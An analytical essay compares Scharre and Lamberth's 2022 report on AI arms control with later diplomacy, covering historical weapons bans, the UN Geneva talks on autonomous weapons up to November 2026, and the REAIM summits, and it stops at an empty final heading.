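# Scharre and Lamberth's 2022 report on AI arms control, compared with later diplomacy

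## What the 2022 report argued

Arms control consists of formal or tacit agreements between states to limit the development, production, fielding or use of weapons. States mostly compete in military technology without such agreements, because they trust each other least when restraint would help most, such as during an intense rivalry or a war. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) tried to explain the exceptions and asked whether states could also agree to limit some military uses of AI. Paul Scharre is director of studies at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, and Megan Lamberth is a former associate fellow in its technology programme.

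Scharre and Lamberth count an arms control agreement as a success if states actually hold back in which weapons they develop, how many they build, or how they deploy or use them, whether or not the agreement is written down. A treaty that everyone signs but nobody obeys is therefore a failure. The report also treats success as a matter of degree. Almost every agreement has violators, and some last only until technology or politics changes, but even partial success can spare some civilians or soldiers.

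Arms control can apply at several stages, from a weapon's development to its use. Non-proliferation agreements, such as the 1970 treaty on nuclear weapons, aim to prevent the underlying technology from spreading. Bans like those on land mines and cluster munitions allow the technology but forbid states to produce or stockpile the weapon. Arms-limitation treaties cap the number of weapons. Other rules restrict only how armies use their weapons in war, and these have the worst record.

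### Desirability and feasibility

Scharre and Lamberth started from two earlier lists by legal scholars. Sean Watts had named six properties that make a weapon easier or harder to regulate: its effectiveness, its novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether field hospitals can treat the wounds, how far it disrupts the social and military order, and its notoriety. In *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), Rebecca Crootof listed eight factors that apply only to bans. She argued that a ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes needless suffering or is inherently indiscriminate, and less likely if the weapon has proved useful or can do something that no other weapon can. A narrow, clear text and an earlier treaty on the weapon also help, as does public pressure, though less reliably. Success also depends on how many states join and which ones.

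Both scholars treat effectiveness as the most important factor, and Scharre and Lamberth agree. They group the remaining factors under two headings. They also add whether states can follow the rule in practice and whether states can tell if others are following it, neither of which appears in their summary of either scholar's list.

Desirability is how much states want to limit a weapon. They weigh its military value against its "perceived horribleness", which includes cruel injuries, indiscriminate effects, a tendency to destabilise a crisis or start an arms race, and any threat to the political order. Scharre and Lamberth find it most plausible that medieval popes condemned the crossbow because it let a barely trained commoner kill a knight. Each state would like to keep the weapon and deny it to its enemies, but an agreement makes it choose between the two.

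Feasibility is whether a limit can work once states want it. It depends on a clear line, a rule simple enough that every party knows what it forbids and knows that the others read it the same way. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a rule a focal point. States must also be able to comply, even during a war and with imperfect control over their forces. They need some means of verification, whether through formal inspection, satellites or spies. The fewer states an agreement needs, the better its chances, provided that the makers and users of the weapon are among them.

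Scharre and Lamberth think that reciprocity, the expectation that the enemy will answer a violation in kind, restrains armies in wartime, and that international disapproval does little. Germany withdrew its sawback bayonet in the First World War after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers they found with one. Bashar al-Assad gassed Syrians who had no way to retaliate. Scharre and Lamberth also describe arms control as path-dependent, because one success makes the next easier, as the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines probably did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They say an agreement's legal status has almost no bearing on the outcome, though Lena Trabucco, of the University of Copenhagen, credits robust institutions with much of the strength of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

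### The historical cases

Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, yet most states have renounced gas, while the nuclear powers have kept their bombs because no other weapon does what they do. Gas still has some military value, so Scharre and Lamberth don't conclude that states give up only useless weapons. It forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. Most states have decided that this gain is too small to justify the suffering and the risk that the enemy will use gas in return.

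The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers succeeded partly because armies give up little by following it. It bans lasers designed to blind people permanently but allows "dazzlers" that blind them temporarily, so an army can still get much the same effect on the battlefield. The protocol also defines the banned weapons by their purpose, whereas a limit on, say, a laser's power might have become outdated as the technology changed. The ban has held, although Scharre and Lamberth concede that it is not obvious why blinding a soldier is worse than killing him.

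Legal limits on submarine warfare failed in both world wars. Under the old law of naval warfare, a warship had to warn a merchant vessel before sinking it and see the crew to safety. A submarine that surfaces to give a warning loses the concealment it depends on, and it has no room for another ship's crew. Germany tried to follow the rules early in the First World War, but Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. By early 1917, Germany was sinking ships without restriction. Governments restated the same rules in 1930 and 1936, but hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

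The failure of the rules on bombing was more instructive. When war broke out in 1939, Britain, France and Germany all accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany then bombed Warsaw, arguing that the law protected only undefended cities and that Warsaw had defences. Poland could barely hit back, but Britain could, and Hitler ordered his air force to attack only military targets there. Then, on 24 August 1940, several German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler launched the Blitz, and neither side managed to restore restraint.

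The same two enemies had large stocks of poison gas throughout and never used it against each other on the battlefield. This is the best comparison in the report because the countries and years are the same, and each side could retaliate with either weapon. The rules differed in clarity. Unlike a complete ban on gas, a rule to bomb only military targets can be broken by degrees, and a lost pilot can break it without anyone having decided to. Governments could also keep gas locked up under central control while their bombers flew every night. The comparison therefore supports the report's claim about clear lines, though it can't quite separate the effect of clarity from that of the ability to comply.

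Their other comparison, between gas in the First World War and gas in the Second, is weaker. In 1914 the law covered only gas delivered by projectiles, so Germany could claim that it broke no rule when it opened canisters by hand at Ypres in 1915. Nobody yet knew what gas could do, and some hoped that it would end the stalemate. By 1939 a 1925 protocol had banned all use of gas in war, generals knew that gas would not decide battles, and every major power had a stockpile to retaliate with. Scharre and Lamberth treat the knowledge of gas's limited value as the key difference. They may be right, but the law and the threat of retaliation had also changed, so this case alone can't show it.

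### What the table of cases adds up to

Appendix B lists 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the cluster munitions treaty, and gives each a short verdict. The authors don't total the verdicts. Grouped by wording, they come out like this:

| Verdict in Appendix B | Attempts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 14 | Blinding lasers; nuclear weapons on the seabed; US–Soviet and US–Russian limits on nuclear arsenals |
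| Generally successful, with some exceptions | 7 | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty; Chemical Weapons Convention; 1997 land mine ban; cluster munitions |
| Mixed or otherwise qualified | 8 | Incendiary weapons; missile exports; anti-satellite weapons |
| Collapsed | 3 | Missile defences; intermediate-range missiles; conventional forces in Europe |
| Short-lived | 3 | Interwar limits on navies; bombs from balloons |
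| Failed or unsuccessful | 6 | Crossbows; bombing of undefended cities; submarine warfare; 1980 land mine rules |
| Unknown | 3 | Ancient bans on poisoned, concealed and fire-tipped weapons |

Excluding the unknowns, 21 of 41 attempts received one of the top two verdicts. That is a surprisingly good record for something Scharre and Lamberth call the exception, because the table counts only attempts and omits weapons that nobody tried to limit.

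Some of the grades are generous. Scharre and Lamberth grade the 1997 land mine ban "generally successful", even though the United States, Russia and China have not joined it. They also quote Crootof's warning that a ban without a weapon's producers and users is hard to call successful. Their definition of success partly supports the grade, since states have destroyed more than 53 million mines and even the United States changed its policy. The table grades the incendiary weapons rules a "mixed success", but the main discussion groups them with the 1980 land mine rules and calls both generally "a miserable failure".

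The table partly supports the preference for outright bans. Three rows are labelled "regulated use" (submarines, the 1980 land mine rules and incendiaries), and none of them counts as a success. But the table has so few rows that the labelling can affect the comparison, and it labels the failed rule against bombing undefended cities "banned use", although Scharre and Lamberth elsewhere treat that rule as a classic case of partial regulation.

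### Why AI is a hard case

AI does badly on most of this test. It is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a submarine, and civilian companies develop much of it. Many states and firms will therefore have it, and many would need to agree to any limits. A rule of "no AI" would also lack the clarity of "no gas", because people disagree about what AI is and armies will use much of it for maintenance schedules and image processing. Scharre and Lamberth compare such a rule to pledging "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century.

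AI is also still developing, which both helps and hinders arms control. States give up a weapon more easily before their armed forces depend on it. But they don't yet know how useful AI is in battle or how much harm it will do, and military leaders who believe it will change everything won't want to give it up. Scharre and Lamberth suspect that much of this belief is hype. They expect it to fade as armies gain experience with real systems, but by then those systems may be too well established to remove.

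States also have difficulty seeing what the other side has. A "smart" bomb can look exactly like a "dumb" one because the difference is in the software, which a state could change after inspectors leave. Scharre and Lamberth consider four ways to address this: inspections, limits on physical features, rules for visible behaviour, and controls on computing hardware. They name drawbacks for all of them except the limits on physical features.

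Scharre and Lamberth still thought that limits on particular uses were possible, because governments in the industrial age had tried to ban or regulate specific weapons, such as gas, exploding bullets, aircraft and submarines, rather than general technologies like chemistry or the internal combustion engine. Those governments could easily define a submarine, and their attempts failed when they did because of how the weapons worked in war. Similarly, a limit on one harmful application of AI doesn't need a definition of AI in general. A rule based on a system's purpose, like the one on blinding lasers, may also survive changes in the technology.

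Scharre and Lamberth name nuclear stability, autonomous weapons and cybersecurity as areas that scholars have already studied. They add that there may be others, and that within each area much depends on how a state applies the technology. They also say that an adversary probably couldn't see limits on AI in nuclear command and control, and that a ban on all small armed drones would be easier to check than a ban on only the smart ones. Some descriptions of the report say it ranks military AI uses by how feasible it would be to limit them, but it gives only criteria from which readers could build a ranking.

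### What they recommended

Scharre and Lamberth's practical advice is modest. They want talks at every level, from official negotiations to unofficial meetings of academics, and they want AI scientists and engineers to take part so that diplomats don't write rules for machines that don't exist. They also want measurements of how fast AI is advancing and spreading. They suggest export controls on key parts of the chip supply chain, but warn that these can push rivals to build their own. Finally, they urge patience. After a first agreement in 1868, on exploding bullets, the leading military powers met to discuss arms control in seventeen years between 1874 and 1938, with fairly modest results.

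In 2023 Lamberth and Scharre published a journal version, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, in the *Texas National Security Review*. They kept the report's test and said more about what to do. They wanted technology companies in the talks, including American and Chinese ones such as Microsoft, OpenAI, Baidu and Tencent, and warned against "ethics-washing", in which fine principles give cover to abuses. They argued that if the United States and China took the lead, other countries' expectations would follow. They also urged Washington to persuade other states to adopt the principles it had published for its own armed forces, including a State Department declaration on military AI.

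The most concrete addition was Scharre and Lamberth's suggestion to begin with "low-hanging fruit", measures that hardly anyone would object to. Their main example is an agreement on how uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave around each other, modelled on the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. This approach relies on path dependence, the tendency of early choices to shape later ones. However, the step they now called most important was to keep control of advanced computing hardware, which is in tension with their call for China to help lead.

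### How far to trust the method

Scharre and Lamberth drew their criteria from cases whose outcomes they already knew, which is normal in history but makes a good fit less impressive. They say that military value matters most for desirability, but otherwise give the criteria no weights or probabilities. When a case doesn't fit, another factor can usually explain it. For example, complicated rules are supposed to fail, yet the US–Soviet missile treaties were very complicated. The authors answer that those treaties needed only two parties and applied in peacetime. The land mine and cluster munitions bans also have intricate definitions, but the authors answer that the complexity is in the fine print. Each answer is reasonable, but together they leave few outcomes that the theory would rule out.

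New START, the last of the US–Russian treaties that Appendix B grades "successful", shows the difficulty. It expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Scharre and Lamberth can easily explain this, since they count temporary success as success and had warned that China's nuclear build-up could upset an arrangement between two powers. But their criteria would also have explained a decision by Washington and Moscow to replace the treaty.

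An earlier comment in the *Yale Law Journal*, *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about bans. It draws on the amended land mine protocol of 1996 to argue that regulation would probably work better than a ban, mainly because the United States, China and Russia are more likely to comply with regulation. Scharre and Lamberth have a strong case against the original 1980 protocol, after which mines piled up by the tens of millions. But they mention the 1996 version only as a disappointment to campaigners and do not grade it in Appendix B, though it might be the strongest evidence against their preference for simple bans.

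Scharre and Lamberth think the closest parallel to AI is the arrival of industrial weapons around 1900. Fujimoto and Benz reason mainly from nuclear arms control, because it has the longest record of hostile superpowers building agreements that they could verify. They conclude that the time for AI arms control may not have come, and that states could start by making their programmes more transparent. Scharre and Lamberth's parallel seems the better one, because nuclear agreements were feasible only since the weapons need rare materials and huge plants, and few states can make them. Still, the two works give much the same practical advice for the near term.

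The best defence of the method is that Scharre and Lamberth claim little for it. They say that their criteria are incomplete and apply to AI only if the past is a guide. A checklist can also be useful without being a theory. A negotiator could use it to decide to narrow a ban, for example, or to ban something that satellites can see. One part of the method also has support from outside their own cases. The 2023 article cites a study by the political scientist James Morrow of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that reciprocity was key to compliance and that one-sided restraint was rare.

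Some outcomes would still be hard for the theory to explain. One would be many states agreeing to intricate rules on using a valuable weapon in war, and keeping to them through an actual war with no way to check on each other. Another would be a few states agreeing to a simple ban on a weapon of little value, then abandoning it even though all could see that the others were complying. Watts came closer to taking that kind of risk, by making a forecast that diplomats in Geneva had ample opportunity to prove wrong. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied the six properties to weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, found signs of both tolerance and resistance, and judged it unlikely that states would soon accept a specific rule with meaningful ratification.

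## Drawing a clear line: the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Watts's forecast has held up so far. Ten years later, no treaty contains a specific rule on autonomous weapons. Diplomats have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2014, and their record tests two claims by Scharre and Lamberth. The first is that simple, complete bans hold better than rules on how armies may use a weapon. The second is that an early ban should focus on a weapon's purpose and leave out the technical details.

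### How the talks work

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that contains the blinding-laser ban. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. After three informal meetings of experts, the parties decided in 2016 to set up a Group of Governmental Experts open to all of them, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group can only make recommendations, and the parties make the decisions at yearly meetings and at a larger review conference every five years.

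Much of the diplomacy has been about the wording of the group's instructions. Campaigners hoped the December 2021 review conference would open negotiations on a treaty. Instead, it told the group to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Two years later, the parties asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). An "instrument" can be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments that opposed a treaty could also agree to this wording.

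The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024, a draft he revised as the talks went on. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the caveat that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Any state could therefore reopen any paragraph until the end. Austria later complained that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

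### What the September 2026 text covers

The group's report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life, and without intervention by an operator. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, In den Bosch said that this definition "does not turn on the purpose for which a system was designed". The group had considered proposals based on purpose but had not adopted them, so it did the opposite of what Scharre and Lamberth recommended.

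The group was probably right to define autonomous weapons by capability rather than purpose. A blinding laser's purpose sets it apart from other lasers, but an autonomous weapon differs from other weapons only in how it finds its target. Under a purpose rule, a state could say that it had designed a drone to wait for an operator's approval, even if a software setting switched the approval step off. The capability wording covers such a drone. It also keeps the main advantage that Scharre and Lamberth saw in a purpose rule, because it mentions no sensor or algorithm that might go out of date. According to another United Nations transcript, Nigeria praised the definition as "technologically neutral" when the group debated it on 31 August.

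The drawback of the final text is its breadth. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points out that earlier drafts spoke of "functionally integrated" components, so equipment counted as part of the system only if the weapon needed it to work. The final text requires only that the components be "operating together". In a modern network, dozens of sensors might feed data to a weapon, and which of them does so can change from one attack to the next. States might then have to carry out legal reviews of equipment that is not a weapon. In den Bosch said the new phrase means the same as the old one, but Sari doubts it.

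The line is hard to apply. Suppose a drone can circle over an area, recognise tanks and dive on them. On Monday an officer spots a column of six tanks on a video feed and sends the drone to attack them. On Tuesday the officer draws a box on a map and tells the same drone to attack any tank inside it.

Tuesday's mission falls within the definition. In den Bosch explained that a system is not exempt when people choose only a category of targets and the machine decides which objects to attack. Monday's mission looks exempt, because the text treats a "specific group of targets" differently when the personnel have determined it themselves. But the drone is the same on both days, and In den Bosch also said that what matters is what a system can do. Governments could therefore disagree about whether the drone is always an autonomous weapon or was one only on Tuesday. Adding a button for the officer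 to approve each strike might not settle the matter if the drone could still attack without approval.

The report follows what diplomats call a two-tier approach, which prohibits some systems and regulates the rest. Delegations disagreed about how strong the prohibitions are. France counted "clear prohibitions" among the report's achievements, while Brazil said the group had diluted them and failed to recognise an existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Turkey declared that the word "must" in the text only reflects obligations that states already have.

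The restrictions call for legal reviews, measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, and ways to hold people accountable. They also require that people can understand how a system will be used and what effects to expect. Earlier drafts had called for reliable and predictable systems whose actions investigators could trace afterwards, and Brazil complained that all these provisions had been removed. France noted that the text also did not cover how to review a modified weapon or how far a system may change the parameters of its own mission, two gaps that matter a great deal for software.

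The text requires control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with the law of armed conflict. Italy noted that people may exercise them "directly or indirectly". Turkey went further and recorded its understanding that the text creates no new legal standard, does not require constant supervision, and allows a machine to act within limits a person authorised beforehand. The officer who drew Tuesday's box could claim to have met this requirement by choosing the area and the type of target. Panama regretted that the report gives no practical guidance on applying judgement and control, and without such guidance it is hard to say the officer would be wrong.

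### Three possible rules

The table below uses Scharre and Lamberth's criteria to grade three rules that states could adopt. The grades are this report's, not Scharre and Lamberth's.

| Rule | Clarity | Military cost | Ease of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomous weapons at all | High in principle, but only as good as the definition | High: armies would lose defences that must fire faster than a person can react, and drones that keep working when the enemy jams their radio link | Low: armies would have to withdraw or alter weapons they already have |
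| None that target people | Fairly high: the test is the kind of target | Moderate: weapons against missiles, radars and vehicles remain | Moderate: an army can choose what its software looks for, but the software can make mistakes |
| None without adequate human control | Low: "adequate" is a matter of degree | Low: each army can decide that its own practice is adequate | Easy to claim and hard to judge |

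A total ban would be as simple as "no gas", but harder for armies to accept because autonomous weapons have more military value than gas did. A ban on targeting people does best overall. It is most like the blinding-laser protocol, because it forbids one especially disliked use and leaves armies with alternatives. However, the rule would have to let machines attack a crewed vehicle such as a tank while forbidding them to look for human beings as such. Armies would also lose more under the ban if they came to depend on drones that hunt infantry. The September text contains no such ban, and campaigners called this a major omission, according to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*.

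The terms the group did agree on are closest to the third rule, which is the least likely to hold by Scharre and Lamberth's criteria. Like a promise to bomb only military targets, that rule can erode gradually without anyone openly breaking it. It is also the only one of the three that the United States, Russia and China have come close to accepting. This gives only a little support to the *Yale Law Journal* comment's case for regulation, because states give up little by agreeing to a non-binding text.

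This also exposes a problem with the historical claim about simple bans. States may agree to simple, complete bans mainly on weapons they can do without. If so, those bans would tend to last even if clarity had no effect, because no state would have a strong reason to break them. The contrast between gas and bombing in the Second World War has the same weakness, since air forces valued bombing far more than armies valued gas. The Geneva talks can't settle the question, because there is no rule in force yet for states to keep or break. They do suggest that the clearer a limit on a useful weapon is, the harder it is to get the states that have the weapon to sign.

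### The November 2026 review conference

Support for a treaty had grown by the time the review conference began. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. A year later, Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 such countries in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Of these, 66 were parties to the convention, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. Midway through the conference, the coalition counted still more support in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

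Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. It failed on 21 November after an all-night session. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, blames Russia. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names the United States and Israel as opponents. The talks required consensus, so any one of these countries could block the proposal, and it is hard to know whether the others would have given way if Russia had.

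The parties agreed instead "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, and left open whether it would be legally binding. The conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said they would start drafting it over the next two years (The Brussels Times, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026). The Swiss foreign ministry called this "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Campaigners called it the lowest common denominator. Both descriptions are fair, because the task has moved from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and now to an instrument, but no state has yet promised to be bound by anything.

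The governments had explained most of their positions at the United Nations preparatory meeting in September. Russia was the bluntest. It said that existing law covers these weapons, that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could even reduce harm to civilians. It accepted that people should keep control but wanted each state to decide how. It also wanted the expert group to remain a place for discussion.

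The United States sounded friendlier and praised the September text. It asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions and technical subgroups, because the group had not had time to agree on how existing law applies or when a modified weapon needs a new review. It also proposed that states voluntarily compare how they follow the law. These are reasonable tasks, but they would also delay any binding rule for years. China said only that it supported developing rules and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone, which left it free to accept almost any outcome.

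European states were divided. Austria wanted negotiations at once, arguing that more discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes. Switzerland wanted a binding treaty but was willing to combine it with political commitments. France could support negotiations but put consensus first. Germany, which had wanted more in the text, asked for work towards "a meaningful instrument". Britain wanted above all to preserve the agreement just reached, and did not mention a treaty. Peru, whose ambassador chaired the committee that handled the issue, saw the remaining disagreements as a reason to keep talking, and asked for a mandate bold enough to make progress and balanced enough to win broad support.

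The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted a new protocol to the convention. Its main reason, given in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), is that users will probably not know who or what these weapons will strike, or when and where. Stop Killer Robots argued that years of talks had already produced enough common ground to start negotiating. There was enough by number of states, but the governments still holding out included those with the most to give up.

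### Why large majorities have not produced a treaty

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Each draft goes first to the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state, and then to the full Assembly. In 2023 the committee approved the first resolution by 164 votes to 5, and the Assembly adopted it by 152 to 4. In 2024 the votes were 161 to 3 in the committee and 166 to 3 in the Assembly. The totals depend partly on which states are present, so small changes mean little. Stop Killer Robots reported that 156 states voted in favour in the committee in November 2025. More importantly, the United States, which had supported the earlier resolutions, voted against.

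These majorities are less impressive than they look because the resolutions ask for little. The 2025 text only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges", and the campaign complained that it did not order another round of informal consultations. A government can vote for such a resolution without accepting any limit on its weapons. The Assembly also cannot overrule the CCW, where a single objection can still block a decision even when 150 states vote for a resolution in New York.

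The Assembly could start treaty negotiations of its own by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, and some governments in Geneva fear a similar outcome for autonomous weapons. Singapore said that a binding treaty without the states that build autonomous weapons would "hardly be considered effective". South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned against taking the subject outside the convention. Many supporters of a treaty have therefore continued to work within the convention, even though opponents can block a treaty there.

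### Weapons already in service

Scharre and Lamberth warned that states find it harder to give up a weapon once their armed forces rely on it. The ICRC now says autonomous weapons are "already a reality". In August 2026 it joined the United Nations in warning that a race towards greater autonomy was "already well underway" (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*).

The evidence in the best-known battlefield case is incomplete. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued retreating fighters the year before with weapons that included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made attack drone. The panel said that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target or killed anybody. This gap matters less under the capability wording of September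 2026, which depends on what the drone can do rather than what it did on a particular day. But that wording also covers existing weapons, which gives their makers a reason to resist strong rules.

Turkey's behaviour fits that explanation. On the last day of the September talks, it insisted that the text should not become a step towards a binding treaty, affect "legitimate research, development and industrial activities", or require anyone to share source code. The states with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were the reluctant ones in November, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP story in The New Indian Express.

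The pattern doesn't prove that deployment caused the resistance. The United States, Russia and Israel already opposed treaty negotiations in 2018, before the fighting in Libya that made the Kargu-2 famous, so their opposition may have come more from the value they expected from these weapons than from dependence on them. France and Germany also have advanced arms industries, but they were more open to an instrument. Dependence could still make a later agreement harder, and the new mandate gives armies two more years to buy and use these weapons while diplomats draft.

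## Which states must join: the REAIM summits and the US Political Declaration

While diplomats in Geneva argued over one kind of weapon, the Netherlands and South Korea sought agreement on military AI in general, but asked much less of governments. They started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. Each summit produced a text that states could endorse without legal commitment. At the first, the United States also put forward its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy.

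These four texts are relevant to three of Scharre and Lamberth's claims: that it matters which states join an agreement as well as how many, that legal status has little effect on success, and that small agreements lead to larger ones.

### What the texts ask of states

The Call to Action that REAIM (2023) issued in The Hague asks for very little. Seven of its 25 paragraphs begin with "We recognise". Its firmest promise is that "we will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions they make with AI. It invites states to write national strategies and principles, which would give outsiders more to inspect than anything else it requests. The endorsers agreed that adopting AI too slowly could put an army at a disadvantage and that adopting it too early could cause accidental harm, so a government could cite the text to justify either speeding up or slowing down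 adoption.

The Blueprint for Action (REAIM, *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, 2024) is more specific about the dangers. It lists AI-enabled weapons, systems that advise commanders in combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations as uses that may deserve particular attention. But it uses the word "commit" only three times, twice for more dialogue and once for helping states build expertise. It also stresses that work on responsible use should "not hamper" research and innovation.

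The Pathways to Action, which REAIM produced in A Coruña, reads more like advice to a defence ministry. It recommends that armies test each system for defined uses, train operators before a system enters service, keep audit trails and have a way to report incidents. Each government should also consider naming a senior official to coordinate this work. These clauses could change what an army does. For example, an army that had tested target-recognition software only in open desert would have to test it again before using it in a city. However, many of the clauses begin with "consider" or "encourage", and states need share information only "where consistent with national security".

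Other parts of the Pathways restate existing duties. States must already obey international law and answer for what their forces do, whether or not a machine was involved. The Pathways also call for legal reviews of new weapons, which a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires of its parties.

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* had already covered much of this. Its ten measures are recommendations, worded as what states "should" do. They include legal reviews, oversight of the riskiest uses by senior officials, training, testing, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly.

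None of the four texts forbids a weapon, limits how many a state may have or rules out a particular use. By Scharre and Lamberth's definition, they would succeed only if they made states show restraint. They could still do so modestly, for instance if an army delayed a system because it had not finished the tests.

### Who endorsed them

Press accounts disagree about China's position in 2023. A Reuters story that ran as Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) left China out of the earlier endorsers. The official list shows that this was a mistake. Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023) has 57 names, including both China and the United States. Reports from The Hague gave slightly higher totals, such as the 60 in Courthouse News' *Countries sign military AI pact at historic summit, but is it enough?*

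The United States was one of 61 endorsers of the Blueprint in 2024, while China sent a delegation to the ministerial meeting but chose not to support the document, according to *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), which cites the South Korean foreign ministry. Neither country is among the 45 states listed in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

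| Summit | States attending | Endorsements at the close | Later count | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 15–16 February 2023 | More than 80 | 57 (official list) | No later list | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 9–10 September 2024 | 96 | 61 | "More than 60" (January 2025) | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, 4–5 February 2026 | 85 | 35 | 40 (26 February 2026); 45 (official list, undated) | No | No |

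Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military* (2024) gives the attendance figure for Seoul, and South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) gives the number of endorsers. Russia, India and Israel are on neither the 2023 nor the 2026 list. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* reported that Russia's invasion of Ukraine was the reason the organisers did not invite it to Seoul.

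The lists changed more than the totals suggest. Only 33 names appear on both the 2023 and 2026 lists. Twelve states had joined by 2026, including Ukraine, Pakistan and Kenya, but 24 names had gone, including Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. These four border Russia and depend heavily on American protection, so they may not have wanted to sign something that Washington had declined. This is only a guess, though, and Finland and Norway also border Russia and did sign.

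### Why China and the United States stayed out

*Dawn* quotes no explanation from either government. Several delegates said tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) also cites the worsening relationship between Washington and Beijing, and European concern that the United States might annex Greenland.

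Afina's explanation fits China fairly well. China endorsed the vaguest text and declined the two more detailed ones. In 2023 it also recommended that states work through the United Nations, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. The Blueprint's sentence on nuclear weapons was probably not the main obstacle, because Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed on a similar principle two months later.

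The same explanation fits the United States less well. Much of the Pathways repeats what American officials wrote in 2023 about testing, training and legal reviews, though it goes further on some points, such as visits to other countries' facilities. The Biden administration endorsed the Blueprint and the Trump administration declined to endorse the Pathways, so the change of government seems a more likely reason for the refusal than the wording.

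### How much the absent powers matter

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters in A Coruña that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". All of them might be safer if everyone accepted limits, but each fears being the only one to do so. Scharre and Lamberth make a similar point about reciprocity. Brekelmans also said that Russia and China were moving so fast that it was urgent to develop military AI as well as to use it responsibly. His remark shows that absent rivals can weaken the resolve of even a summit's founders.

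The dilemma doesn't apply to every clause. An army gains from testing its own software and training its operators whether or not its enemy does the same, because a drone that mistakes a friendly truck for a hostile one endangers its owner. The Netherlands and Singapore could help each other with both without waiting for Washington or Beijing. But a crisis hotline is useless if the rival doesn't answer, and an offer to exchange visits does little to calm a rivalry if only allies accept.

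RSIS argues that REAIM can survive without the superpowers because middle powers created it. This is convincing for the clauses on testing and training, which make up much of the Pathways, but less so for measures to prevent unintended escalation. The argument would be weaker still for a real limit on a useful weapon, because states would have to give something up.

Scharre and Lamberth were right that a count of endorsers can mislead. The total rose from 57 at The Hague to 61 in Seoul, even though China endorsed the first document and not the second. But the summits can't show how badly an agreement fails when key states don't join, because endorsement never involved giving up a weapon.

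### The Political Declaration after 2023

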